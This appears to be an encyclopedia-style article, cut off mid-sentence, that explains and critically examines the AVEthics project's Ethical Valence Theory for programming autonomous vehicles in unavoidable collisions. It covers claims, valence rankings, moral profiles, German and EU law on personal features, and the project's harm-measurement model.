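# The AV Ethics Project and its Ethical Valence Theory for autonomous vehicles

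## The French project and the problem of unavoidable collisions

The Ethical Valence Theory (EVT) is a method for programming a self-driving vehicle to act when it can no longer avoid a collision. Evans, de Moura and colleagues describe it in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2020 article in *Science and Engineering Ethics*. Under the theory, everyone in or near the vehicle has a moral claim not to be harmed by it. The software determines whom the vehicle protects by weighing these claims together with a ranking of road users that should reflect what the public finds acceptable. People choose the rule for this weighing in advance.

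### The AVEthics project

The article came out of AVEthics, a project that the French National Research Agency supported with 149,825 euros, a small grant for three laboratories. Ebru Dogan of VEDECOM, a research institute in Versailles, coordinated the project. Her partners were the robotics laboratory ISIR and the philosophy group Sciences, Normes, Démocratie, at two Paris universities that now form Sorbonne Université. The project was due to run for 36 months from September 2016, so the funding period ended about a year before the article appeared. *Ethics policy for automated vehicles* (Dogan, 2016), the summary for the agency, gave the original objective as recommendations for a "societally acceptable ethics policy".

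In 2016, Dogan, Chatila and colleagues set out a fuller plan in *Ethics in the design of automated vehicles*, which divided the work between philosophy, robotics and psychology. One of the paper's six authors was Jérôme Perrin of the carmaker Renault, though the agency does not list Renault as a partner.

In the philosophical part of the project, Dogan and colleagues objected to the common practice in robot ethics of taking an existing moral theory, Kantian or utilitarian, and trying to turn it into code. They thought the choice of theory was arbitrary, and they saw no way to reproduce in software the capacities that let people think morally at all. They proposed to treat the vehicle as a "modular artificial moral agent", an idea that the philosopher Stéphane Chauvier, one of the team, had developed. Such a machine has a few goals and a correspondingly narrow ethics, with code that keeps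 its behaviour sensitive to the rights, interests and needs of everyone it affects.

Dogan and colleagues wanted the vehicle's ethics to work from cases, without general principles, but they recognized a difficulty. To hit a dog rather than a cyclist, a vehicle seems to need the principle that human life counts for more than a dog's. They proposed that software sort what the sensors detect into morally relevant categories and give each category a number, which the control algorithms would take into account. It is doubtful that this removes the principle, because a table in which cyclists score above dogs expresses the same rule, and somebody has to choose the scores. Dogan and colleagues partly concede this when they call the choice of categories a moral issue in itself.

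The plan added a numerical "self" value for vehicles with people on board, because such a vehicle "may not share an ethics of self-sacrifice". The design therefore included partiality towards passengers before the project had surveyed anyone about it. This partiality appears again in 2020 in the moral profiles, the rules for settling conflicts between passengers and people outside the vehicle.

The numbers are called valences, a term taken from a 1938 study of human drivers by the psychologist James Gibson and his co-author Laurence Crooks. Gibson and Crooks described driving as movement through a "field of safe travel", which they defined as the "field of possible paths which the car may take unimpeded" (quoted in Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020, *Which parts of the road guide obstacle avoidance?*). Obstacles form the edges of the field and have a negative valence for the driver. The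 field itself has a positive valence, strongest down the middle, where the edges are farthest away (Grüner and Ansorge, 2017, *Mobile Eye Tracking During Real-World Night Driving*). Kurt Lewin also used the term in his psychology, and Gibson took Lewin "quite seriously", according to Mace in *J. J. Gibson's Ecological Theory of Information Pickup*.

The word "valence" changed meaning between Gibson and Crooks's 1938 study and the EVT. For Gibson and Crooks, an obstacle or path has a valence according to how it matters to an individual driver trying to get through, so a wall and a pedestrian both repel. The 2016 plan still defined valence as roughly the hazard weight of a possible action. By 2020 it meant a person's rank, based on features such as age, and represented how acceptable society finds it to spare that person. Kolekar and colleagues note that the 1938 study was qualitative and has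 had limited empirical validation. This hardly affects the EVT, which doesn't rely on the study's findings and borrows only the word and a general picture of an agent that responds to the pulls of its surroundings.

On the robotics side, the team distinguished between the uncertainty that arises because software may misclassify an object and the uncertainty that arises because a manoeuvre may not go as intended. They meant to try several mathematical treatments of the first (fuzzy, belief-based and Bayesian), to look for the best action under both, and to study decisions a vehicle might make jointly with other vehicles, pedestrians and the road infrastructure. Ethical recommendations had to be translated into speed, braking, following distance and steering. They also had to be traceable, because any crash would raise questions of liability and insurance. For testing, the team planned a "serious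 game", a game with a research purpose, which they could connect to a driving simulator so that human drivers faced the same dilemmas. Nelson de Moura's doctoral project under the roboticist Raja Chatila was more ambitious. *Governing Automated Vehicle Behavior*, the project description at his Paris doctoral school, EDITE, includes a system that learns from users' decisions as well as applying its own policy.

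The project's psychologists suspected that safer roads overall might not be enough to make people accept automated vehicles, since a person can find the collective gain too small to justify a rare risk to herself. Earlier research suggested that people who know little about a new technology rely on their trust in the organisations behind it, and that facts about an organisation's competence no longer persuade people when the issue has high moral importance for them. The team planned to test a model in which acceptance depends on trust in competence, trust in integrity and shared values. They would also collect judgments of different ethical principles through the game and through surveys of end users and stakeholders. The 2020 article presents the philosophy and a simulation but does not include a survey.

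### Why a crash can pose a choice

In ordinary traffic, a programmer seldom has to choose between people. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023), a later chapter by four of the five authors, explains that the vehicle can then satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, for instance by slowing down or leaving more room when it overtakes a cyclist. The claims conflict when a collision is inevitable, or when a risky manoeuvre sets the passengers' safety against somebody else's.

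Suppose a pedestrian steps out too close for the vehicle to stop in time. Braking in a straight line puts the risk on the pedestrian, while swerving into a wall puts it on the passengers, so neither option is neutral. According to EDITE's description, a risk that nobody can avoid "can be at best redistributed". Who should bear it is a moral question. Human drivers mostly escape this question because they react in a split second and work out their reasons afterwards. Software follows instructions that people wrote beforehand, with time to think, so it is fair to ask those people for their reasons.

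The 2023 chapter argues that neither product safety nor the design principles that already govern intelligent systems, such as transparency, accountability and privacy, can settle this question. Its example is a coffee machine with one dose of sugar left and two people in front of it, a thirsty customer and a person with dangerously low blood sugar. The machine can be perfectly transparent and accountable and still need a rule for deciding who gets the sugar. The example succeeds against design principles but is weaker against product safety, since a safety engineer could adopt the rule "minimise total expected injury", which does give an answer. But that rule is also a moral position, because it lets small injuries to many people outweigh a grave injury to one.

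Evans and colleagues begin their article with the toll of road traffic, an estimated 1.35 million deaths and up to 50 million injuries a year. They note that even under optimistic forecasts, automated vehicles would prevent only 90% of accidents. Applied crudely to deaths, that would leave 135,000 a year. Most of those crashes need not be dilemma situations, which the article defines as moments when every action open to the vehicle breaks at least one of its duties. A stationary vehicle that a lorry hits from behind, for example, has no decision to make. The article describes dilemma situations as arising "occasionally" and gives no estimate of their frequency. Its figures therefore support the claim that people will go on getting hurt, but give little indication of how many of them an ethics of crashing could help.

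In an opinion on automated driving for which Chatila was one of two rapporteurs, CNPEN, France's pilot committee on digital ethics, objected to saying that a vehicle "chooses" its victim, as VP-IP Chair's *Conference Autonomous vehicles* (2021) records. CNPEN's *Le « véhicule autonome »* (2021) defines human autonomy as the ability to set one's own goals and choose one's actions freely, and says that no vehicle has it. The committee also discussed unavoidable accidents but made no recommendation about them. The 2023 chapter likewise says that machines cannot make ethical decisions, though what they do has ethical effects. A vehicle's "deliberation" in the EVT is therefore a calculation under a rule for which people remain answerable.

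### The trolley problem and its critics

People discussing such crashes usually turn to the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in a 1967 essay. The driver of a runaway tram can let it kill five workers or steer it onto another track, where it will kill one. Philosophers use the case and its many variants to work out when it is permissible to harm one person to save others. Surveys of public opinion on self-driving cars have relied heavily on the case's obvious likeness to a vehicle with failing brakes.

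Several philosophers think the trolley problem is a poor guide to policy. Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that it differs from real accidents involving autonomous vehicles in important ways. The tram driver decides alone and on the spot, whereas many parties decide in advance how a vehicle is programmed. The deaths in the tram case are certain, while a vehicle's software must work with probabilities. The thought experiment also sets aside legal and moral responsibility, which are part of any real accident. Johannes Himmelreich added in 2018 that the ethics of these vehicles lies largely in mundane situations, such as how fast to approach a crossing with a poor view. Geoff Keeling defended the relevance of trolley cases in 2019, though Evans and colleagues list him among the critics.

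They respond briefly that an ethics policy is better understood as a set of procedures for dilemma situations than as a computed answer to the trolley problem. This partly answers the criticism, since people set the EVT's rules beforehand and its calculations include probabilities. It does not answer the objection about responsibility, because the strength of a claim depends on how badly a person would be hurt, not on who caused the danger. It also does not answer Himmelreich's objection, because the EVT applies only once every available action breaks a duty. By then the vehicle has already approached the crossing, and its speed on the approach often determines whether anyone gets hurt.

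### Public acceptance against moral theory

Evans and colleagues begin their argument for a new kind of method with public adoption. Automated vehicles will bring their promised benefits only if people use them widely, and people will not use vehicles whose behaviour they find unacceptable. A reasonable ethics policy must therefore respect what the public expects. They see this as a strong reason to prefer moral theories that leave common-sense morality as it is. They conclude that most forms of utilitarianism, deontological ethics (the ethics of duties) and Rawlsian contractarianism (principles that people would agree to under fair conditions) are "in trouble".

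They then argue the opposite case. Public opinion contains prejudice, ignorance and egoism, and a vehicle that copied it would copy those too. Some writers even hope to make machines better than people by building them as pure moral reasoners. The result, in a phrase the authors take from the philosopher Derek Leben, would be "morally superior robot villains" that act on correct principles and horrify everyone around them. So a policy should be acceptable enough for people to trust it and moral enough to leave out the worst of what they want. The authors do not say where that balance lies, but offer an architecture that can hold many different policies.

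Several steps in this argument are open to dispute, beginning with the link between crash rules and adoption. The authors state this link conditionally ("if we accept the claim") and rely on work by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, who found that people approve of vehicles that sacrifice passengers to save a greater number, but would rather ride in one that protects them. This is evidence about stated preferences, and buyers may never look into a crash rule. The project's own 2016 plan also gave reasons to think that acceptance depends a good deal on who backs the technology.

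The step from acceptance to moral theory is weaker. The fact that a policy must be popular to work does not show that an unpopular theory is false. Utilitarians in particular have an easy reply to this argument against their theory. If the benefits of automated driving depend on adoption, then utilitarianism itself recommends whatever crash rule will get the vehicles adopted, so the argument is an application of the theory.

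It is also unclear whose acceptance counts. Buyers and passengers decide whether to adopt the vehicles, so a policy that aims at adoption will tend to favour them over pedestrians, unless pedestrians can influence it through politics or the law. The authors mean to include the expectations of everyone on the road, but the argument from adoption does not by itself justify doing so. They also acknowledge that moral preferences differ between societies, which makes "common-sense morality" a different standard in different places.

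Public bodies had already settled part of the ethics policy that the EVT leaves open. According to CNPEN's summary, the 2017 rules of a German government commission forbid distinguishing between persons in a dilemma situation and sacrificing people who have no part in the vehicle's use. The EVT's architecture also has built-in ethical commitments. It considers each person's claim separately and does not add up the claims of several people against the claim of one, which is hard to reconcile with a policy that only minimises casualties. Its moral profiles also treat the people inside the vehicle as a separate group from those outside, much as the "self" value did in 2016.

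## Claims, valences and moral profiles

In the EVT, claims represent individual welfare, so the worse the injury a person faces, the stronger their claim. Valences represent public opinion. When the vehicle cannot satisfy everyone, the moral profile determines how much claims and valences each count.

In a note to their article, Evans and colleagues call the work a "what if" study and present their settings as illustrations, so an objection to one ranking or profile does not refute the theory. But the theory needs some ranking that is detailed enough to reflect public opinion and that a manufacturer could lawfully use, and it is not obvious that one exists.

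### Claims as reasons

Evans and colleagues treat each claim as a pro tanto reason, meaning one that favours an action but can be outweighed by stronger reasons. A promise to meet a friend is a pro tanto reason to keep walking, but an injured stranger on the way is a stronger reason to stop. In ordinary traffic, the vehicle has good reason to put its passenger's safety first. When a collision becomes unavoidable, the claims of pedestrians and cyclists give it reasons to do something else. The vehicle should then do what it "most ought" to do, which is to act on the strongest reason.

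The idea comes from the competing claims model in distributive ethics, the study of how to share benefits and burdens. The article credits the model to the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Alex Voorhoeve. In its simplest form, one compares people in pairs and helps the person with the most at stake. Suppose a vehicle can spare a pedestrian a broken spine or spare each of four passengers a bruise. A utilitarian adds up the bruises, which would outweigh the broken spine if there were enough passengers. Under pairwise comparison, the pedestrian wins however many passengers there are, because no single passenger has a claim nearly as strong. The authors think the model gives an initial reason to regard the EVT as utilitarian. This is odd because, although both approaches start from welfare, philosophers usually turn to competing claims to avoid adding up benefits and burdens as utilitarians do.

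### The argument for favouring passengers

Common-sense morality is about more than welfare. Most people think that some acts are wrong even if they would lead to the best overall result, and that people may give some priority to themselves and their families. Philosophers call the first kind of principle an agent-relative constraint and the second an agent-relative option. The EVT is meant to gain public acceptance, so its developers argue that it has to accommodate both.

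The authors base their case for giving passengers some priority on what passengers expect. A passenger probably expects her vehicle to favour her and her family, especially when she could die, partly because she sees it as a surrogate that acts on her behalf. A vehicle that never gave her any priority would ignore ties that matter greatly to her and would resemble the "morally superior robot villain" that the authors want to avoid. They conclude only that being the vehicle's passenger is one relevant consideration alongside everyone's welfare. This does not require the vehicle to be a person or to have moral status.

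The expectation alone justifies little, because pedestrians presumably expect that other people's cars will not run them over. The surrogate idea is more promising. If a person may protect her own child ahead of a stranger, she can plausibly have an agent do it for her, much as a client has a lawyer. But the permission people ordinarily claim is mainly to refuse a sacrifice, and it is much less clear that it allows them to move a danger onto a bystander. A vehicle that brakes in its lane instead of swerving into a wall refuses a sacrifice on its passengers' behalf, whereas one that swerves into a cyclist to spare them moves the danger onto someone else. The EVT cannot capture this distinction, because a claim depends on the injury and a valence on who the person is.

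### What the theory takes from Scanlon

Evans and colleagues call their mixture of welfare and special ties "bizarre", and it leads them to the contractualism of T. M. Scanlon. According to Scanlon's 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, an act is wrong if every set of principles that permits it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Like this view, the EVT gives weight to good results, general obligations and special obligations. It also adopts two of Scanlon's restrictions on what may count as a reason. One rules out appeals to the impersonal goodness or badness of an outcome, such as the total amount of injury in the world. The other admits only a principle's implications for individuals, so people cannot pool their complaints. Evans and colleagues value these restrictions because they prevent the vehicle from adding up claims.

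The theory differs from Scanlon's in who chooses the moral principles. Scanlon's agent asks which principles others could reasonably reject, whereas the EVT vehicle assesses the claims around it and applies the principle its designers installed, without comparing it with others. The authors concede that this principle "may or may not" pass Scanlon's test. They describe this arrangement as a division of labour between designer and machine, and compare the designers' part to the conceptual phase of Value Sensitive Design, a method for building moral values into technology from the start. They call the result a pluralist form of act consequentialism under contractualist constraints.

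This departure matters more than the authors suggest. In Scanlon's theory, the restriction to single persons is part of a test that justifies principles. The EVT keeps the restriction in its calculation but does not require designers to run the test, so the software could just as well use a principle that people could reasonably reject.

Valences are also hard to fit into a contractualist theory. A pedestrian's complaint against a principle is supposed to rest on what the principle would do to him, but his valence depends on what other people think about saving someone like him. A 40-year-old who is given lower priority than a teenager for that reason seems to have the sort of complaint that Scanlon takes seriously.

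### Valences and the sample ranking

Evans and colleagues use "valence" for the degree to which a person's identity meets a set of criteria of acceptability. In their theory, the valence determines how much weight the vehicle gives that person's claim in its deliberation. This differs from the usual sense in moral philosophy, where the valence of a reason is whether it counts for or against an act.

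They do not lay down the criteria. Candidates in the article include age, gender, height, health, income and occupation, as well as a person's tie to the vehicle as its passenger. The information could come from surveys, from the vehicle's sensors, from communication with other vehicles and devices, or from the passenger herself. The authors' example uses only age and type of road user:

| Rank | Road user |
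|---|---|
| A | Pedestrian aged 0–18 |
| B | Pedestrian aged 65 or over |
| C | Vehicle passenger aged 0–18 |
| D | Vehicle passenger aged 65 or over |
| E | Pedestrian aged 18–65 |
| F | Vehicle passenger aged 18–65 |

They justify the order by citing recent studies that suggest people in Western societies prefer to spare the young and the vulnerable, and cite the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare. Respondents tended to spare the young at the expense of the elderly, which supports the high rank of children but not the rank of people over 65. The elderly seem to rank above other adults because they are physically frail. However, frailty affects how badly a collision would injure someone, and the claim is supposed to measure that. Exposure to injury does not explain the whole order either, since a 70-year-old inside a car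 (D) ranks above a 40-year-old on foot (E).

### Moral profiles

A moral profile supplies a criterion of rightness, a rule that makes one action right and the others wrong. It determines which claims the vehicle responds to, when it responds, and what difference the valences make. Evans and colleagues offer two profiles, both of which separate passengers from everyone else as one way to honour the special obligation to passengers.

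Under risk-averse altruism, the vehicle protects the road user with the highest valence unless the passengers' risk is severe. The rationale is that a passenger may accept some injury for the sake of others, but not death or a seriously disabling injury. The authors hope this profile would ease public fears of "killer cars".

Under threshold egoism, the vehicle protects its passengers unless the risk to someone with a higher valence is severe. Evans and colleagues think this could be socially acceptable if the valences gave priority to highly vulnerable people, such as small children and the disabled.

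The moral profiles' names are misleading when every option threatens severe injury to everyone involved, because the "altruist" vehicle then protects its passengers and the "egoist" vehicle protects the others.

The profiles also treat valences differently from what the metaphor of loudness suggests. Risk-averse altruism ranks the people outside the vehicle strictly by valence, whereas a loudness setting would multiply the strength of each claim, so that a strong claim with a low valence could still prevail over a weak claim with a high one. Suppose that the vehicle must hit either a child at walking pace or an adult pedestrian at 50 kilometres an hour, and that its passengers are safe either way. The profile minimises the expected harm to the child, so it directs the vehicle at the adult, however strong the adult's claim is. It uses claims only to decide between road users of equal rank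 and to determine when the passengers' risk counts as severe, whereas the theory's description suggests a general weighing.

### Does the theory add up claims after all?

Two statements in the article seem to conflict with its ban on aggregation, the adding up of different people's claims. One is that the vehicle's goal is to "(maximally) satisfy as many claims as possible", in proportion to their strength. As a rule for dilemmas, this is aggregation, since the vehicle would let one person die to spare several others a lesser injury. It makes better sense as a description of ordinary traffic, where the vehicle can usually satisfy everyone's claims. The authors present it as a goal for the vehicle "as it moves through its environment", and then require the vehicle to act on the strongest reason in dilemmas. But a separate model controls the vehicle in ordinary traffic, so on this reading the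 statement describes an ideal that the EVT never applies.

Under the other statement, a vehicle that has to compare several people with several others gives preference to the group with "the larger number of users with a high classification". A car carrying passengers of ranks C and D therefore takes precedence over one carrying passengers of ranks C and F. This rule counts valences, not claims, but under risk-averse altruism the valence determines whom the vehicle protects. Counting valences can therefore bring back through the ranking what the ban keeps out of the calculation of harm.

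One reading avoids this by comparing the highest-ranked member of each group, setting equal ranks aside, and continuing until one group has the advantage. In Evans and colleagues' example, the two Cs cancel out and D outranks F, so no claims are added together. Two children would take precedence over one because the second child breaks a tie, and Scanlon himself allows an additional person to break a tie between equally strong claims. On this reading, however, one child would also take precedence over ten pensioners. If "high classification" instead covers ranks A to D together, the ten pensioners would take precedence. Evans and colleagues do not say which reading they intend, though a programmer would need to know.

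A strict ban also fits badly with the theory's aim of public acceptance. Most people approve of saving the greater number, and a theory meant to leave common-sense morality as it is would need a reason to override such a familiar judgment. Voorhoeve's version of the competing claims model offers a compromise in which weaker claims can add up if they are strong enough to be relevant beside the strongest one. Work on the EVT cites him but does not use this idea.

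### Objections to valences

Evans and colleagues themselves raise the main objections to valences, the most obvious of which is discrimination. They quote the German ethics commission's 2017 ban on "any distinction based on personal features (age, gender, physical or mental constitution)", and accept that it would leave little more than categories like "cyclist" and "pedestrian". They also argue that finer criteria would let the vehicle follow public opinion more closely, but the commission prohibits most of them. In their conclusion, they grant that the theory "quite clearly discriminates" and ask, without answering, what should happen if the survey data threaten civil or human rights.

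Age causes a further problem because it can count twice. A society may value the elderly for their wisdom or prefer the young, and either attitude would affect the valences. Older people are also more likely to suffer serious injury or death in a collision, which strengthens their claims. The authors advise keeping the two effects apart when designing surveys and analysing the results. This is sensible but difficult, since a respondent who would spare an old man may be doing so because he is frail. The article's numerical example does not count age twice, because its measure of harm ignores an individual's age. Age affects only the ranking, so the example includes frailty in the valence rather than in the claim, where the theory puts it.

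Evans and colleagues take a harder case from a 2014 paper by the engineer Noah Goodall. A vehicle must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. If it minimises harm, it hits the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive, and this gives riders a reason not to wear helmets. If it hits the rider without a helmet, it appears to punish people for breaking the law.

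The worry about incentives is probably weaker than the objection about fairness, since a rider is far more likely to need a helmet in an ordinary crash than to meet a vehicle choosing between two motorcyclists. Hitting a rider because he took precautions is unfair however rarely it happens.

The authors suggest that it might be wise to leave helmets out of consideration, although a helmet plainly affects a rider's claim. Alternatively, surveys could establish the public's views, and the valences could reflect them. But the problem starts with the claims, because a vehicle that responds to the strongest claim will spare the rider without a helmet however carefully the designers choose the valence criteria. To prevent this, they must either exclude helmets from the measure of harm, so that claims no longer follow welfare, or use valences to override that measure. The article is inconsistent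 about leaving helmets out of consideration, since it later lists "helmet-wearing-cyclist" among the characteristics that valences may reflect.

Evans and colleagues' general reply is that the vehicle's deliberation does not depend solely on valences, so the choice of criteria should matter somewhat less. But it still matters more than they hope, since age alone decides the outcome in the example of the child and the adult pedestrian.

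### The law on personal features

Germany wrote part of the commission's rule into its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The current text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), with amendments up to May 2026, covers driverless vehicles in approved areas, much the kind of vehicle the EVT is meant for. Such a vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If harm is unavoidable, the system must give the highest priority to protecting human life. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it may not weight those lives further by personal characteristics.

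The sample ranking fails this requirement. Ranks A and E describe two pedestrians who differ only in age, and a vehicle that chose between their lives on that basis would break the law. The statute's ban on weighting is narrower than the commission's rule, because it covers danger to life but does not mention lesser injuries. The accident-avoidance clause also leaves out the commission's principle that a vehicle must not sacrifice people who have no part in its use. That principle conflicts more with the moral profiles than with the valences, since both profiles can direct a crash at a bystander to protect the passengers.

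A similar rule is in force across the European Union. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which binds every member state directly, governs the approval of automated driving systems for vehicles that operate in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between hubs or park themselves. When a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system must not discriminate by personal characteristics, as *Top priority*, a post on a Slovak law blog, explains. A French manufacturer could therefore not obtain approval under the regulation for a vehicle that used the sample ranking.

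The French ethics committee CNPEN identified two ethical questions about dilemmas in its opinion. It asked what criteria the algorithm uses to distinguish between the people present, and what method it uses to select an action. In the EVT, valences answer the first question and moral profiles answer the second. The committee listed five options without recommending any. Local authorities could ban the vehicles from some areas, or the vehicles could keep to separate lanes. The software could choose at random, follow explicit rules laid down in legislation, or treat a dilemma like any other situation. The EVT is closest to the explicit rules, but under that option the legislature would set the rules, whereas the EVT lets designers derive its ranking from surveys.

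That difference matters because the theory appeals to what society accepts. In a book that Hölzer reviews in *Enter Technico* (2025), Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair argue that the people must decide whom to save. Surveys and elections are both ways to consult them. German legislators have excluded personal characteristics whatever surveys may find, and their decision has at least as strong a claim as a survey to represent what society accepts.

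### Ranking only by type of road user

Evans and colleagues suggest that ranking types of road user by vulnerability might satisfy even the German commission. Lutge (2020) gives this some support in *Ethical questions and issues identified in the field of autonomous driving*. He rejects personal characteristics as a basis for balancing risks but accepts "more objective features of traffic participants", without specifying them. The expert group of Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) went further in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, advising the European Commission that vehicles may have to behave differently around pedestrians or cyclists to give them the same protection as other road users.

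A ranking of this kind would probably escape the legal objection. A pedestrian may be a passenger an hour later, so the rule does not permanently disadvantage anyone. (Defenders of age-based priority argue similarly that everyone who lives long enough passes through every age.) Much would depend on how the designers defined the types of road user, since types such as "wheelchair user" and "adult with a pushchair" would bring disability and parenthood back into the ranking.

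The expert group's proposal also differs from a ranking because it aims at equal protection, so the special treatment of cyclists should stop once their risk is no higher than anyone else's. A ranking has no such stopping point, so under risk-averse altruism a pedestrian facing a bruise would still come before a passenger in another car facing a broken neck. Bonnefon and colleagues wanted a vehicle's behaviour in unavoidable crashes to emerge from how it distributes risk at all times, with no separate order of precedence for emergencies.

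The change would also leave valences with little effect. Without age, the six ranks become two, with pedestrians above vehicle passengers. Most of the difference between these ranks comes from exposure to injury, which the claims already cover. Ties would be common, and the authors acknowledge that the measure of harm can decide a tie. The theory would be easier to defend, but it would lose most of what valences were meant to add, a detailed record of whom the public would rather save. Four of the five authors redefined valences in 2023.

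## How harm is measured and an action chosen

The EVT takes over only in a dilemma. In ordinary traffic, a planner built as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for choosing actions whose results are uncertain, drives the vehicle. The model has five parts: the states the vehicle can be in, the actions open to it, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward for each action, and a discount constant between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. Evans and colleagues describe a state by the vehicle's position, direction, speed and steering angle. Other road users influence the planner only through the reward and are not part of the state.

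The planner values a state *s* by the best action available there:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here *r* is the immediate reward of action *a*, γ is the discount constant, and *p* is the probability that the action leads to state *s′*. An action is therefore worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the vehicle is likely to end up. (The article leaves γ out of this equation, apparently by mistake, since it has just defined it.)

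*Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles* (De Moura, Chatila and colleagues, 2020), a companion conference paper by the same five authors, specifies the reward. The vehicle is rewarded for keeping to its route and arriving on time, and penalised for breaking traffic rules or coming too close to others. This reward does not estimate injuries, so the authors use a separate procedure for dilemmas. That procedure keeps the planner's states, actions and probabilities but replaces the reward with a measure of harm.

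### The three duties

At every step, the software checks each available action against three duties: not to endanger the passengers' lives, not to endanger the lives of other road users, and to obey traffic regulations. If every action breaks at least one duty, ethical deliberation begins. The model detects collisions by representing vehicles as rectangles and pedestrians as squares and checking whether the shapes overlap. Any contact counts as a collision, so even a bump at walking pace can start deliberation.

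Because of the third duty, more situations count as dilemmas than the word suggests. Suppose a fallen tree lies too close for the vehicle to stop, and the only way past is across a solid line. Every action then breaks a duty, although crossing the line hurts nobody. The authors hold that avoiding harm takes precedence over the traffic code, provided the vehicle can return to a safe state afterwards. De Moura and colleagues avoid this complication by defining dilemmas only in terms of collisions.

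Once deliberation has begun, however, the procedure does not account for traffic offences. It adds no penalty for the act of swerving into the oncoming lane itself, and it does not treat a driver more favourably for having kept to her own lane.

### The measure of harm

To measure the strength of a claim, the vehicle needs a number for injury. The calculation starts with the velocity that two road users share after they collide. The authors treat both as points that stick together and apply the conservation of momentum:

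$$m_k v_k+m_l v_l=(m_k+m_l)\,v_f$$

The masses *m* include any passengers, *v<sub>k</sub>* and *v<sub>l</sub>* are the velocities at impact, and *v<sub>f</sub>* is the final velocity. The lighter road user undergoes the larger change. Harm to road user *k* is that change multiplied by a vulnerability constant:

$$h_k=c_k\,\lVert v_f-v_k\rVert$$

If the vehicle hits a wall, its final velocity is zero. If it hits a pedestrian, the authors assume that the pedestrian takes on the vehicle's velocity and the vehicle does not slow, so its occupants suffer no harm. The momentum equation would give almost the same result, with the vehicle's velocity changing by less than 0.5 m/s in their example.

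The vulnerability constant depends on the probability *P* of a serious injury at a given closing speed Δv:

$$c=\frac{1}{1-P(\Delta v)}$$

A 10% chance of serious injury gives a constant of 1.11, a 50% chance gives 2, and a 90% chance gives 10. Under this formula, harm would approach infinity as the chance of serious injury approached 100%. "Serious injury" here means at least one injury of grade 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 0 to 6.

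Each vehicle has a single harm figure for everyone inside it, so a child and an adult in the same car have equally strong claims, and three injured passengers count the same as one. The authors acknowledge that they cannot account for how people are sitting or how strong each car is. They would have preferred separate injury curves for different vehicles and directions of impact, but public crash databases seldom contain the details needed.

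### Where the severe thresholds come from

The moral profiles also need a threshold between severe and tolerable collisions. Evans and colleagues set it at 6.94 m/s (25 km/h) for pedestrians and 7.78 m/s (28 km/h) for frontal crashes between vehicles. The thresholds for other impacts are 10.56 m/s from the rear, 5.56 m/s on the driver's side and 6.39 m/s on the passenger's side. Evans and colleagues apply the vehicle thresholds to single-vehicle crashes as well.

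For pedestrians, the EVT takes its figure from Kröyer's *Is 30 km/h a 'safe' speed?* (2015), which found that severe injuries in Swedish accidents were rare where the mean travel speed was below 25 km/h. His thesis, *Accidents between pedestrians, bicyclists and motorized vehicles* (2015), defines mean travel speed as the average speed of all vehicles passing a spot and distinguishes it from speed at impact. The EVT uses the figure as if it were a collision speed. Since drivers often brake before they hit someone, the impact speeds in Kröyer's data were probably lower than the mean travel speeds.

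The number may still be about right for an ordinary car. *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians*, from the American Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), puts the risk of serious injury at 9% when a car of median height hits a pedestrian at 15 mph (6.7 m/s). The risk is higher with a pickup of median height, and it rises faster as speed increases. This matters because the automated vehicle in the article's example is a BMW X5, a tall sport utility vehicle.

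The vehicle thresholds come from *Exploration of vehicle impact speed* (Jurewicz, Sobhani and colleagues, 2016). The same team's earlier paper, *Proposed vehicle impact speed* (2015), explains that the underlying American data describe front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55 who wore seat belts. The relationships between impact speed and injury would need adjustment for younger or older people, but the EVT's example puts a child in each car and a person over 65 in one of them.

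Jurewicz and colleagues also found no simple relationship between speed and injury for crashes into roadside hazards. They suggested 29 km/h (8.1 m/s) as temporary guidance, which is the speed of a standard crash test against a rigid pole. At that speed, the occupants of a car with a top safety rating should face little risk. The EVT's 7.78 m/s for a wall is close to this. Jurewicz and colleagues had doubts about the 10% cut-off itself, and preferred to rank road designs by how close they come to eliminating serious injury. A cut-off is riskier in the EVT than in road design, because crossing it can reverse whom the vehicle protects.

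A more basic problem is which speed to compare with the threshold. For collisions between vehicles, Jurewicz and colleagues use Δv to mean a car's own change in velocity during the crash, while Evans and colleagues use it to mean the closing speed. When two cars of equal mass collide head-on, each one's velocity changes by only half the closing speed, so a crash can count as severe under one definition but not the other.

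### From harm to action

A manoeuvre may not go as intended, so the vehicle calculates the harm of each possible outcome and weights it by its probability:

$$h_k^{\text{exp}}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,h_k(s,s',a)$$

An action usually succeeds with probability 0.8 and produces the result of each of its two neighbouring actions with probability 0.1. An action at the edge of the range, such as the sharpest turn, has only one neighbour, so it succeeds with probability 0.9 and produces that neighbour's result with probability 0.1. These probabilities are fixed, illustrative values, not measured from vehicle behaviour.

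The model assumes perfect perception, with exact data on everyone's position and the vehicle's own motion, although misclassification was one of the main problems the project's 2016 plan set out to solve. Leaving out perception errors favours the theory, because the sample ranking requires software to distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old in an emergency, and a mistake would change whom the vehicle protects.

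The vehicle also calculates only one step ahead, half a second in the simulation, on the grounds that the crash follows immediately. Evans and colleagues admit that this choice could lead to a second dilemma, but they doubt that the vehicle's responsibility extends much beyond the immediate future, especially if a longer calculation would make it react too slowly.

This is a reasonable defence once a crash is unavoidable, but a short horizon can also create dilemmas that looking further ahead would have prevented. In one of de Moura and colleagues' simulations, extending the horizon by one step let the vehicle avoid a crash but raised the computing time from 60 to 802 seconds.

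Evans and colleagues give the full selection procedure only for risk-averse altruism, as their Algorithm 2. After calculating every harm, the software proceeds as follows:

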